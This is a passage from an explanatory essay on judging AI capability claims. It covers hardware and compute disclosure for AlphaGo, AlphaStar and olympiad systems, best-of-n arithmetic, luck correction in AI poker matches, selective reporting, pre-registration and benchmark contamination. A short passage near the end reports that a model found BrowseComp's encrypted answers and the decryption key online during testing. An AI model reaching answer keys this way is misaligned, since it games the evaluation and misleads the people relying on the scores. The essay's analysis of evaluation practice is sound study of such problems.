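Viewers could study every move live but could not see the computer. AlphaGo ran on a Google cloud server in the United States, and a DeepMind employee placed its stones on the board. Accounts of the hardware differ. By one account, AlphaGo used about as much computing power as it had against Fan, while The Economist reported 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs. Google also said it had used its own specialised chips. A few days after the match, *Mission Control Room* (2016), a post on a Go forum, pointed out that there had been a control room on site as well as processors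 in distant data centres, and that compliance with the rules may have rested on mutual trust. It did not suggest that anyone had cheated.

Some players thought the amount of hardware was unfair in itself. The Associated Press's *Human Go champ says machine not superior despite 1:4 defeat* (2016) quotes Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, as saying that players at his level struggle to improve even slightly, while AlphaGo had hundreds of computers and could play hundreds of practice games a day.

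He may have understated the amount of practice. DeepMind trained the network that evaluated positions in the Nature version on 30 million positions, each from a different game that the program had played against itself. A person playing five games a day would need more than 16,000 years to play that many. Silver and colleagues report that training the three main networks took 50 GPUs about 29 days in total, not including the work of generating the games.

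Preparation is a weaker objection than hardware, because human professionals also prepare for years and nobody counts that time against them. It matters more whether each side could prepare for the other. Lee's games were public. Professionals had AlphaGo's games against Fan, and the University of Toronto reported that, based on those games, they did not consider AlphaGo an obvious favourite against Lee. But the program had changed since October. A rating chart in the *AlphaGo tutorial slides* lists the Nature program as version 13 and the Seoul program as version 18. Yoo Changhyuk, head coach of Korea's national team, said in the Google DeepMind press material that Lee would easily beat the October version, but that nobody knew how much it had improved since.

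DeepMind had recent games it could have shown Lee. Shortly before the match, AlphaGo played three games against itself that the company published only in September, six months after the match, according to the American Go E-Journal's *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”* (2016). Lee did get an explanation of the algorithm. He said the day before the first game that it had made him more nervous, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Lee still sure of beating AlphaGo*.

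The rules also suited the program in one respect. The player who moves second in Go gets compensation points, set at 7.5 under the Chinese rules used in the match. Silver and colleagues say they had trained AlphaGo's position-judging network specifically for 7.5 points. DeepMind prepared for questions about whether Chinese rules put Lee at a disadvantage and whether the company had set the rules in AlphaGo's favour.

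Asked about his lack of information on AlphaGo, Lee told reporters, "Basically, my lack of ability is the problem", according to The Korea Times (2016). Later results support him. Around the end of 2016, a newer version running on a single machine with four of Google's chips won sixty online games in a row against professionals. Ke Jie could study those games before he played the same version in May 2017, and he still lost all three games. So neither large numbers of computers nor secrecy explains why AlphaGo beat the best humans. But nobody could have known that in March 2016, and observers had no way to find out how strong the Seoul version was on ordinary hardware.

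### AlphaStar's hands and eyes

DeepMind faced a different argument about fairness with AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft II, in which players command armies in real time. In January 2019 the company showed recordings of AlphaStar beating two professionals 5–0 each. Human players can click only so fast, and their screen shows only part of the map at a time. DeepMind noted that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions per minute, fewer than its opponents. Critics replied that it acted far faster and more precisely during crucial fights.

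Both could be right, because an average doesn't rule out short, fast bursts. A player who makes 100 actions in five seconds and 180 in the other 55 also averages 280 a minute, but acts at a rate of 1,200 a minute during those five seconds. AlphaStar could also see everything visible to its units anywhere on the map, without moving a camera. One of the professionals then beat a version that had to move a camera, but that version had also trained for less time, so the camera may not have been why it lost. Later in 2019, DeepMind limited AlphaStar to a camera view and to 22 actions in any five seconds, and it still reached the game's Grandmaster league. This result was easier to interpret because the action limit applied to the short bursts that people had complained about.

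### Three days and four and a half hours

Elapsed time is an equally poor measure of how much computation an AI system uses on an olympiad problem. Google DeepMind's 2024 entry combined two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, and scored 28 points, one short of gold. The company said the systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others. In 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI reported gold-level scores within the students' limit of four and a half hours per session.

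The change from days to hours may have come from greater efficiency or from using more machines. In a hypothetical comparison, a run on 20 machines for three days takes 1,440 machine-hours, while a run on 1,000 machines for four and a half hours takes 4,500, about three times as much computing. Luong and Lockhart said that Deep Think used "parallel thinking" to explore and combine several possible solutions at once, but nobody outside Google knew how many.

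A time limit caps how much thinking a student can do, but not how many copies of a model can work at once. It still restricts the longest single chain of reasoning, since a model can't build on a lemma before proving it, and it matters to customers who need an answer quickly. But readers can infer almost nothing about cost from it.

In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold*, Marcus and Davis (2025) listed the cost per problem among the things neither company had revealed. They also wrote that the IMO supervised Google DeepMind's run, which is hard to reconcile with the IMO president's statement that it could not validate the computing power. One reader commented that the achievement would count when an isolated system managed it on 100 watts of electricity. That would test efficiency, but a system that solves a problem very wastefully has still solved it. The reader was right, though, that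 "the same conditions as the students" covers only some of the conditions.

ByteDance's result shows how much extra searching can matter. Its system, which wrote proofs in Lean, solved four of the six 2025 problems, a silver-medal performance. Scientific American noted that the systems working in Lean had needed days. ByteDance then let its system search for longer, and it proved a fifth problem, which brought it to gold level. Both medal levels are accurate, but readers need to know how much searching each one took to interpret them.

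Differences this large also appear when the model stays the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13 points on the 2025 paper in MathArena's test of public models, too few for a bronze medal. With Huang and Yang's scaffolding, it then produced solutions to five of the six problems. Marcus noted that two of the solutions had initially needed hints written for those problems, and praised the pair for saying so. The disclosure let readers discount those two solutions and still learn something from the other three.

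### What fifty attempts do to a score

The simplest way to use extra computing power to score higher is best-of-n, which means producing n answers and submitting only the one judged best. Tao's imagined team leader did the same with his six students' answers. This would help human contestants a lot. Only six of the 630 contestants in 2025 got full marks on problem 6, but if an organiser picked fifty contestants at random and submitted the best of their answers, there would be a 39% chance that it was a complete solution.

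If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 0.1, this gives 10% for one attempt, 65% for ten and 99% for fifty. The effect on a whole contest is greater. A model that solves each of five problems with probability 0.1 would solve all five once in 100,000 tries if it had one attempt at each. With fifty attempts at each, it would produce correct solutions to all five 97% of the time. The laboratory could run all 250 attempts at once and finish well within the students' time limit.

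But the system also has to recognise the correct answer. Suppose an AI judge reads every draft and passes 90% of the correct proofs and 10% of the wrong ones. The system submits a random proof from those that passed, or from all the drafts if none did. Out of a hundred drafts, about ten are correct and ninety are wrong, and about nine of each pass. Half of the proofs that pass are therefore wrong, so the system's chance of submitting a correct proof can't exceed 50%, however many drafts it writes.

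In general, if the judge passes correct proofs with probability a and wrong ones with probability b, the success rate approaches

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

as n grows. Reducing b from 10% to 1% raises this ceiling from 50% to 91%. The table shows the chance of submitting a correct proof when p = 0.1.

| Attempts | Perfect judge | Judge passes 1% of wrong proofs | Judge passes 10% of wrong proofs | No judge, random choice |
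|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 59% | 43% | 10% |
| 50 | 99% | 90% | 50% | 10% |

Over five problems with fifty attempts each, the chance of submitting five correct proofs is 97% with the perfect judge, 60% with the stricter of the two imperfect judges and 3% with the more lenient one. Most of the achievement may therefore lie in the judging. Lean comes close to a perfect judge, which is one reason long searches like ByteDance's can succeed. A system that reaches gold through best-of-n with proofs in ordinary prose must be good at spotting its own mistakes, a valuable ability that the score alone doesn't show.

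The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but real attempts tend to fail together. A model might solve one problem in ten every time and never solve the other nine. Its average success rate is also 10%, but fifty attempts would not raise its score. Most models probably fall between these extremes, so an outsider can't use the formula to work out a single-attempt score from a best-of-50 score, and the developer has to measure and report both.

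A developer can honestly report the best of fifty attempts (best-of-n), since customers can pay for fifty attempts too, but the claim is misleading if the developer lets readers assume that the result came from the first attempt.

### What a developer should disclose

Five facts are enough to make most scores interpretable: the time taken, the total tokens or cost, the number of attempts, the method of selection and the tools. Suppose that the laboratory with the invented gold medal added this to its notice:

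> The model worked for four and a half hours in each session. It wrote 100 drafts per problem and 600 million tokens in all, which would cost $6,000 at our public price for a similar model. A second copy of the model chose which drafts to submit, without human involvement. Neither copy had any tools or internet access.

A reader can now work out that each draft took about a million tokens and cost about $10, and that an answer of contest quality cost about $1,000. A customer who asks the model once gets a single $10 draft and shouldn't expect gold-medal performance from it. Another laboratory can try to match the score with the same budget.

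Readers also need the number of attempts, the total tokens and the dollar cost together, because each can be misread on its own. Attempts are hard to count meaningfully for systems like Deep Think, which combine partial solutions instead of writing separate drafts, so total tokens are a safer measure of how much such a system did. But a token from a large model takes more computing than one from a small model, so dollars are better for comparing companies. An unreleased model has no price, though, and a company may sell tokens at a loss, so the developer should say whether it used its internal costs, a public price or an estimate.

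DeepMind published more than this about AlphaGo. Silver and colleagues gave processor counts, time limits and the length of training, and included the two informal losses when they could have reported only the 5–0 result. Companies still publish such figures when it suits them, as Axiom Math did for its Putnam proofs.

The commercial objection to publishing these figures is that they would help rivals more than readers. Nobody was going to build a large business on a Go program, but olympiad systems are closely related to products that companies sell. Rivals could use an exact cost and a token count to work out how little a company spends to run its model, and therefore how far it could cut its prices. They could also learn from the number of drafts and the method of selection which technique worked and how much it would cost to copy. A company might reasonably refuse to publish this about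 a model that it won't release for months. It might also refuse because "gold medal for $6,000" is a less impressive headline than "gold medal", and outsiders can't tell which reason is the real one.

Less exact disclosures would protect most of the secrets and still answer the reader's main questions.

| Fact | Full disclosure | Coarser form |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Start and finish for each problem | Whether every answer met the students' limit |
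| Computing | Total tokens and cost | Cost per problem to the nearest power of ten |
| Attempts | Drafts and restarts for each problem | Average score from single attempts, beside the main score |
| Selection | The full procedure | Whether a person, a model or a proof checker chose |
| Tools | Every program and data source | Categories, such as web search or code |

Rounding the cost to a power of ten hides a company's profit margin but still separates a $10 answer from a $1,000 one. The single-attempt score is even more useful and reveals less. If the invented laboratory reported that its model averaged 12 points on single attempts and 35 after selection, readers would know that the ordinary product was far from a gold medallist, but rivals would not learn how many drafts the model needed to reach the higher score. The company should still disclose whether a person chose the answers, because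 otherwise it hasn't made a claim about an AI system's unaided ability.

A company that objects to publishing even rounded figures could give the exact ones to an outside auditor under a confidentiality agreement, and the auditor could publish a sentence such as "the run cost less than $10,000". The company could also post a hash of the figures on the day of the announcement and publish the figures themselves a year later. Cottier estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls at least ninefold in a year, so rivals would learn little from the old figures about what the company could do by then.

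## Luck, selective reporting and pre-registration, with the poker matches as evidence

A company can disclose its computing power, attempts and tools exactly, and its score may still be due to luck. The role of luck is easy to see in poker because every hand starts with a random deal. Researchers have tried to separate luck from skill in four matches between AI programs and professionals, but they have described similar evidence in very different ways.

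All four matches used no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, shares up to five public cards with the others, and may bet any amount up to all their chips. Three matches were heads-up, with two players in each hand. Players measure results in big blinds, the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. A professional hopes to win about 5 big blinds per 100 hands, and a heads-up player who folds every hand loses 75 big blinds over the same number.

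The table gives each program's winnings in big blinds per 100 hands, with 95% intervals. The intervals for Claudico and Libratus are estimates.

| Program | Hands | Opponents | Result in chips | Result after statistical correction for luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claudico, 2015 | 80,000 | Four leading heads-up specialists | −9.2 ± 10 | none |
| DeepStack, 2016 | 44,852 | 33 recruited professionals | +49.2 ± 22 | +48.6 ± 4 |
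| Libratus, 2017 | 120,000 | Four leading heads-up specialists | +14.7 ± 8 | none |
| Pluribus, 2019 | 10,000 | 13 professionals, five at a time | −7.0 ± 17 | +4.8 ± 5 |

### Claudico's "statistical tie"

Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, played 20,000 hands against each of Dong Kim, Jason Les, Bjorn Li and Doug Polk at a Pittsburgh casino. Ganzfried (2015), one of its three creators, reports in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* that the humans together finished 732,713 chips ahead. With a big blind of 100 chips, that is 9.16 big blinds per 100 hands, almost twice what a professional hopes to win.

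The university's press release, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015), called this a "statistical tie". In it, the project's leader, Tuomas Sandholm, said that a tie with such talented players was "a tremendous achievement". The Los Angeles Times' *Artificial intelligence bot vs. the poker pros* (2015) reported that he had already insisted the match was a draw while the last hands were being played. Ganzfried called the result a relatively decisive win for the humans, significant at the 90% confidence level but not at 95%.

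The organisers reduced the role of luck by duplicate dealing. They paired Polk with Les and Kim with Li, and put partners in separate rooms. Whatever cards Polk held against Claudico, Claudico held against Les. If one human wins 5,000 chips with aces against the computer's kings, and his partner loses 10,000 with kings against the computer's aces, the humans have lost 5,000 overall with the same cards, so the computer probably played better. The luck of the deal cancels only when both partners' results are added together, so Li's individual lead of 529,033 chips is poor evidence that he was the best of the four. Some luck remains even in the combined result, because if one partner folds early and the other plays on, the later cards affect only the one still playing.

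Whether "tie" was a fair description depends on the standard error, which is roughly how far a measured average tends to fall from the true one. It equals the standard deviation of a single hand divided by the square root of the number of hands. Ganzfried doesn't give the standard deviation, but Libratus's later match against similar opponents provides an estimate. Libratus won 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands over 120,000 hands, with a reported significance of 99.98%. That implies a standard deviation of about 14 big blinds per hand. For Claudico's match, the standard error is therefore

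14 / √80,000 ≈ 0.05 big blinds per hand, or 5 per 100 hands.

The humans' lead was about 1.85 standard errors. If the two sides had been equally good, one of them would have finished at least that far ahead about 6% of the time, which is consistent with Ganzfried's account. The 95% interval runs from a Claudico win of about 0.5 big blinds per 100 hands to a human win of about 19.

Sandholm was right that the result missed the usual standard, but "tie" suggests there was evidence that the two sides were about equal, and the match provided none. The result made a useful advantage for Claudico very unlikely, while the humans could still have had a very large one. To show a tie, the organisers would have needed a narrow interval around zero. Narrowing it to 5 big blinds either side would have taken about 300,000 hands, or eight weeks at the same pace.

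### How AIVAT removes luck

Few professionals will play for eight weeks, so researchers at the University of Alberta and Charles University looked for a way to learn more from each hand. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) describes a four-step method.

1. The evaluators choose a value function, which estimates how much the AI can expect to win from any position.
2. Each time the dealer turns a card, they compare the estimate after that card with the average estimate over all the cards that could have come. They subtract the difference from the AI's result.
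3. They make the same correction for the AI's own random choices. Good players bluff unpredictably, and a bluff can happen to come at a lucky moment. The AI's program contains the probability of each choice, so the evaluators can work out the average.
4. They replace the AI's final result with a weighted average over all the private cards it might have held after the same betting. The opponent couldn't see those cards, so he would have acted the same way.

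Suppose the AI's expected winnings are 2 big blinds before the last card, a lucky card raises them to 12, and the AI then wins 15. Step 2 subtracts the 10 that came from the card, leaving 5.

The corrections average out to zero over many hands, so a poor value function removes less luck but doesn't favour either side. An earlier version of the work, *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016), tested the method on a toy version of poker. The method cut the standard deviation by 99.8% when both players used the strategy behind the value function, but by only 75% when the opponent called and raised at random.

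In DeepStack's match, the reduction in standard deviation was 85%. The number of hands needed is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so the researchers could reach the same conclusion with 44 times fewer hands.

AIVAT requires the probabilities with which the AI chose its actions, which usually only its developer has. Anyone with a record of the hands can correct for the luck of the cards, but an outsider usually needs the developer's help to check the full calculation.

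### DeepStack's opponents

DeepStack came from the same group of researchers. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) report that it beat 33 professionals from 17 countries by 49 big blinds per 100 hands in late 2016. With AIVAT, the margin was more than twenty standard errors from zero. Luck can't explain that margin, but how impressive it is depends on how strong the opponents were.

The International Federation of Poker helped recruit DeepStack's opponents, and the researchers accepted only people who described themselves as professionals when they registered. Burch and colleagues contrast this pool with the heads-up specialists who later played Libratus. Brown and Sandholm went further in January 2018, writing in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that no earlier AI had "defeated top human players in this game", which implies that DeepStack's opponents were not top players. Brown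 and Sandholm had an obvious interest in making this claim because they created Libratus.

The results give the criticism some support. Two of the eleven players who completed the full 3,000 hands lost about 101 big blinds per 100 hands, more than they would have lost by folding every time. The eleven lost 39 on average, and the 22 who stopped early lost about 74.

Some players may have had little reason to try. The researchers offered prizes of 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars to the best three who finished. Playing 3,000 hands one game at a time took about 37 hours at the average speed, and a player who fell behind early could expect no prize money.

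DeepStack also passed a test that didn't depend on human opponents. The researchers tested it against a program designed to find its weaknesses, which had full access to DeepStack's probabilities. That program lost by at least 35 big blinds per 100 hands, although it had beaten several earlier poker programs by more than 300. The evidence therefore supports the researchers' claim of "expert-level" play, but it doesn't show that DeepStack could have beaten the world's best specialists.

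### Libratus and its overnight repairs

Carnegie Mellon returned to the casino in January 2017 with Libratus, which played four top specialists over 20 days for a $200,000 prize pool. The university's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* gives Libratus's final lead as $1,766,250 in chips. The sample was large, and the lead was more than three standard errors.

It is less clear which version of Libratus won, because the program changed during the match. Its basic strategy was computed for a simplified game with few bet sizes. When the professionals used other sizes, part of the program identified where this helped them most and calculated proper responses overnight. According to Communications of the ACM, the professionals' basic plan was to look for weaknesses, and these repairs foiled it.

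Repairing Libratus during the match wasn't unfair, because the professionals could change their play too. But the margin is an average over a series of slightly different programs, each adapted to these four people, so it supports a claim about Libratus together with its repair system and supercomputer. A copy frozen on the first morning might be a much weaker opponent.

Claudico had also changed during its match, but by human decision. Its creators thought it was choosing the wrong hands for its very large bluffs, so partway through they removed the largest bets from part of its strategy. Kim later told Ganzfried that, according to the players' analysis, those bets had been making money. Claudico may have lost chips because of the change, and the single published margin covers the hands before and after it.

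### Pluribus, which lost chips and won the match

In 2019, Pluribus, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon and Facebook, played against five professionals at a time, each of whom had won at least a million dollars at poker. Over 10,000 hands, it lost an average of 7 big blinds per 100 hands. Using AIVAT, a method that reduces the effect of luck on results, its developers estimated that it had played well enough to win 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, and they called it superhuman.

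This is a legitimate use of the method. The standard error of the chip count was 8.8, so the loss was almost no evidence about skill, and AIVAT reduced the standard error to 2.5. But the result then depended on the correction, and Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, have since shown how someone could abuse it. Using the published hands, they adjusted the value function to make Pluribus appear to win by 93 standard errors, then adjusted it again to make Pluribus appear to lose by 95. They did the same for every human player. When they adjusted the function only to make the results look precise, all 14 players appeared to win more than 200 big blinds per 100 hands, even though one player's winnings in poker are another's losses.

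The corrections average to zero only if the evaluators choose the value function without looking at the hands. Kim and Sandholm conclude that evaluators should choose it before the match. They stress that the original Pluribus result was correct and that they know of no study that broke this rule. They couldn't repeat the original calculation because they didn't have Pluribus's probabilities.

The choice of significance test mattered too. Pluribus's corrected margin in 2019 was 1.92 standard errors. Its makers used a one-sided test, which checks only for evidence that the AI was better. An equally matched program would do this well about 3% of the time. A two-sided test, which checks for a difference in either direction, gives about 5.5% and misses the usual 5% limit. The humans' lead over Claudico in 2015, at about 1.85 standard errors, would also have passed a one-sided test and failed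 a two-sided one. A one-sided test is reasonable when the question is whether an AI is better than people, but readers can be sure that the result didn't influence the choice only if the evaluators announced the test beforehand.

### An olympiad has six hands

An IMO exam has six problems, far fewer than the number of hands in even the shortest of these matches. Each problem is much more informative than a hand, because luck has much less effect on proving a hard theorem than on winning a hand of poker. But six problems are still too few to rank systems of similar ability.

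Suppose that model A solves 80% of olympiad problems and model B solves 70%. On a six-problem paper, B scores higher than A 23% of the time and they tie 25% of the time, so the better model wins only about half of the contests. The standard error of the difference in their solve rates is about 0.61 divided by the square root of the number of problems, so a 10-point difference would reach two standard errors only after about 150 problems, or 25 years of olympiads at six problems a year.

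Giving both models the same exam paper works like duplicate dealing in poker, because neither can benefit from an easier set of questions. Repeated runs also show how much a model's score varies by chance. Neither method helps if the six problems are badly spaced in difficulty, as Epoch AI thought they were in 2025.

Its argument uses ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, whose scale gives easy problems a 5 and what he calls brutal ones a 50. The five problems that OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's models solved were rated 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25. The one they failed was rated 50. Google had already reported in May that Gemini Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from the American olympiad, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 IMO. The new models might have been able to solve problems rated 30, 40 or 45, but the exam had none, so it couldn't show whether they had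 matched or surpassed AlphaProof.

Human difficulty ratings are an imperfect guide to which problems are hard for AI. The problem rated 5 was the easiest on the exam for people and needed a simple geometric observation, but none of the public models that MathArena tested solved it. The two experimental models solved it with paragraphs of algebra, which was a new achievement.

The five proofs, with one submission each, are better evidence of reliability, as Epoch AI accepted. A model that solves such problems 60% of the time would get all five right in 8% of contests, while one that solves them 95% of the time would do so in 77%.

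### The best of 27 equal entrants

The poker matches were public knowledge before they began, so the organisers couldn't have hidden a bad result. A company that tests its models in private can choose which results to publish.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented selective reporting on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's rating. The site let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4. The site's operators disputed parts of the paper.

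Choosing the best of several versions is sensible product development, and some of the 27 were presumably better than others. But even if all 27 had been equally good, one would have ranked first by luck. The next table assumes that every entrant has the same true ability and that each measured rating has a standard error of 10 points.

| Equal entrants | Average overstatement of the best | Chance that the best looks at least 20 points too good |
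|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 2% |
| 5 | 12 points | 11% |
| 10 | 15 points | 21% |
| 27 | 20 points | 46% |
| 100 | 25 points | 90% |

With 27 entrants, the winner appears to have a lead of two standard errors, and a reader who sees only the winner's result may take this for a real improvement. The effect is stronger on an olympiad paper. A model that solves 70% of problems gets all six right about 12% of the time. If a laboratory privately enters 27 such models, there is a 97% chance that at least one gets a perfect score. The laboratory can publish that model's six proofs, and every marker will agree that they are correct, but the same model would solve about four problems on average on the next paper.

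A second test would expose this, because the winner's luck doesn't carry over to new problems. Readers could also discount the result if the laboratory said how many models it had entered.

Choosing when to stop has a similar effect. Chettupalli and Dingari studied how often useless skills for AI agents pass tests with a nominal error rate of 5%. When the examiner repeated a standard significance test after every question and stopped at the first good result, useless skills passed 20% to 34.5% of the time. Even with a test designed for repeated checking, a useless skill that its author submitted 20 times had a 42.4% chance of passing at least once. Dividing the permitted error among all the attempts, making each test stricter, reduced this to 2.4%, but an examiner can do that only if someone counts the attempts.

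### What a pre-registration has to fix

Pre-registration makes most of these choices visible if the plan is specific enough. The plan "We will test our model on the olympiad" would rule out almost nothing. The table shows a stronger plan that the laboratory with the invented gold medal could have written before the contest.

| Item | Entry in the plan | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Hashes of the model and scaffolding, with no changes after 14 July | Repairs during the test that readers don't hear about |
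| Tasks | All six problems, in the official English wording | Leaving out a problem that went badly |
| Number of runs | Ten separate runs of the whole paper | Presenting the luckiest run as typical |
| Scoring | The average total from two named outside markers, with all ten totals beside it | Switching to the best total or a kinder marker |
| Stopping rule | Stop after the tenth run; repeat a run only if the hardware fails | Continuing until a good score appears |
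| Publication | All results by 1 August, whatever they are, with the number of other models tested | Silence after a failure |

PREP-Eval, the protocol by Carro and colleagues, places such a plan before data collection. In the first three of its six phases, evaluators set their goals and criteria for success, choose methods, decide how they will analyse the results, and write a project plan. They register all this at the end of the third phase. In the last three phases, they collect and analyse the data, draw conclusions, and report the results and any departures from the plan.

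The protocol is too loose for a competition-style claim. It lets a laboratory keep its registration private and wait until after the analysis to decide how and where to communicate the results. A laboratory could therefore follow every phase, get a bad score and tell nobody. To prevent this, the plan must include a promise to publish the results, and an outsider must hold a copy of the plan.

Evaluators can also cheat by running the test first and "pre-registering" it afterwards. Carro and colleagues suggest that public registration discourages this, because reviewers may ask for changes that can't be made to a finished study. A contest offers better protection. If the laboratory files its plan on 14 July and the organisers keep the problems secret until the 15th, the laboratory can't have tried them before filing.

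### Work that nobody can plan

Many researchers object to pre-registration on the grounds that they learn most from what they didn't expect. For example, an engineer may notice halfway through a test that the model keeps running out of space for its proofs, and under a fixed plan she seemingly couldn't do anything about it.

Carro and colleagues reply that a registered plan leaves evaluators free to change course and only shows which decisions they made in advance. The engineer can fix the problem, run the model again and publish both scores, with the second marked as exploratory. Claudico's creators could have removed the large bets and still given readers a clear result by reporting the hands before and after the change separately.

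If the exploratory score looks important, the laboratory can confirm it by freezing the improved system, registering a new plan and testing the system on problems the laboratory hasn't used. Old olympiad papers are good enough for exploring, and the next new paper can be used for confirmation. When new data are scarce, evaluators can divide what they have. In one experiment, Kim and Sandholm split the Pluribus hands into ten parts and evaluated each part with a value function trained only on the other nine, so no hand influenced its own correction.

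Registration takes time, but Carro and colleagues say that most of it is planning the evaluators would have to do anyway, and that it is cheaper to discover a missing measurement before an expensive test than after it. They also accept that their protocol is poorly suited to purely exploratory studies and very short deadlines. A laboratory can still publish an unexpected result immediately, as long as it says that it had no plan and how many other things it tried.

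## Whether the system had seen the questions before

A laboratory can register its plan and report every run but still mislead readers if the model had already seen the questions. Students can benefit from a leaked exam too, but they have time to study only a few thousand old problems, whereas a model's training data may include much of the mathematics on the public internet. Outsiders rarely know exactly what is in that data.

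### Four routes to the questions

A question can reach a model through its training data, live internet access, a developer who holds the test, or a close variant of an old problem. A newly written contest closes only some of these routes.

| Route | How it happens | Effect of a newly written contest |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Web pages or practice sets in the data contain the questions or answers | Closes it if training ended before the questions became public |
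| Live internet access | The system finds the answers online during the test | Closes it only until someone posts the questions or solutions |
| Developer holds the test | Staff train the model on the questions, or use them to choose between versions | Closes it if the organisers keep the questions from every developer |
| Close variants | The data contain an old problem that needs the same idea | Leaves it open |

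Test questions can enter training data without dishonesty. Developers collect web pages on a huge scale, and *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) points out that these pages include blog posts, teaching materials and worked solutions as well as the test's own files. It adds that some developers deliberately include test questions to raise their scores.

Internet access can also contaminate a test without anyone intending it, because a system that searches for useful facts may find the answer key. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six sets of medical questions to AI agents that search the web. On one older set, an agent could find the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions online. Leaks raised overall scores by up to 4%.

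A leaked answer doesn't always change the result. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported 11 unintended solutions on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the model still got eight right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Encrypting the answers may not prevent leaks. The Decoder reported that the same model had found BrowseComp's encrypted answers and the key online.

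Olympiad organisers can't close this route for long, since solutions may appear online before the AI entrants' deadline.

Close variants of test questions are the hardest to exclude. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for them in the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its data. They looked for examples that share the core of a test question but not its wording, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They found at least one variant for 76% of the questions in a test based on Codeforces, a programming contest site, and for every question in MBPP, a set of simpler programming exercises. They searched only 1% of the data from the main training stage, so the true figure for Codeforces is probably higher.

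Students practise on old problems, so it isn't unfair for a model to do the same. If a laboratory claims only that its model can win an olympiad medal, it hardly matters whether the model trained on close variants of the questions. It matters much more if readers take the medal as evidence that the model can find ideas nobody has written down.

### How much exposure raises a score

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by deliberately contaminating models. They trained small language models from scratch on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which contains 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. The models had 34 million to 344 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

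Models trained on ten or fewer copies of the test problems solved hardly more of them than models trained on none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped, and some heavily contaminated models solved nearly every problem. For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2% of its training text, far more than a few leaked web pages would.

The models had memorised the solutions without learning the mathematics. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, no model solved more than 0.04% of them. Scores also fell sharply when the researchers made the models choose words more randomly. At the usual randomness setting, the most contaminated models lost up to 97.5% of their score, while lightly contaminated ones lost about half. Longer solutions were affected more because a single wrong word can throw off a memorised solution.

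Even one copy had a subtler effect. Almost all the contaminated models predicted the text of the solutions better than the researchers estimated a clean model could with unlimited computing power. But these models were tiny by current standards and could do almost no competition mathematics unaided, so the study can't show how much a few copies would help a model that can already solve many of the problems.

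In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) tested larger models, with 7 billion and 31 billion parameters, on 2,048 programming tasks. Nobody could solve the tasks by reasoning, because the correct answer to each was an arbitrary choice from four possible values. Singh trained two copies of each model, giving each copy the answers to a different half of the tasks. This let Singh compare, for every task, a copy that had seen the answer with one that hadn't.

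Seeing each answer 64 times in training raised accuracy only 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points above the 25% expected from guessing. Unlike in the MATH experiment, the advantage persisted after rewording, at 3.2 to 10.3 points. Changing the task's structure reduced it to 2.8 to 5.6 points. The advantage probably persisted because Singh's models had to remember only one value, while Schaeffer's had to reproduce a whole solution. Readers could not correct an olympiad score by subtracting either experiment's figures.

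Training on close variants of some benchmark questions can also raise scores on the benchmark's other questions, even when the training data contains no variants of those. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about four in every 10,000 of Olmo 3's training examples were variants of any given MBPP question. They then trained three models on data that included variants of half the questions in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles, at the same rate. On the other half, these models scored 10 to 11 points higher than models trained on clean data. In related experiments, the gains mostly didn't carry over to similar tests, although some of those tests were too hard for the model to show much improvement.

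New olympiad problems prevent a model from recalling the answers, but the style of the problems and the techniques they usually require change little from year to year. A model can therefore get better at this kind of test without a similar improvement elsewhere.

### How the checks work and fail

The most direct check is to search the training data for text that overlaps with the test. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, describes a search for any run of eight tokens that also appears in a test question. The developers checked the data against 208 tests and removed the documents that matched any of the 18 tests whose results they report. They found matches in at most 0.026% of the documents in any part of the data. They acknowledge that the search misses paraphrases and translations.

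Spiesberger and colleagues measured how much such searches miss by applying several developers' published filters to the variants they had found. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the Codeforces variants, and all the filters together removed 10.9%. Together they removed only 0.6% of the MBPP variants. Such searches can miss even exact copies, since one of Olmo 3's training sets contained at least 49.5% of a logic test on which its developers had reported results. The developers have since corrected this.

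*IronLLM* (2026) describes an additional search by meaning, which converts passages into lists of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. This can find reworded questions, but someone still has to decide which matches give away the answer. Only the developer can run either search on private training data. Outsiders could check Olmo 3 because its data are public, but for most leading models they have to trust the developer's report.

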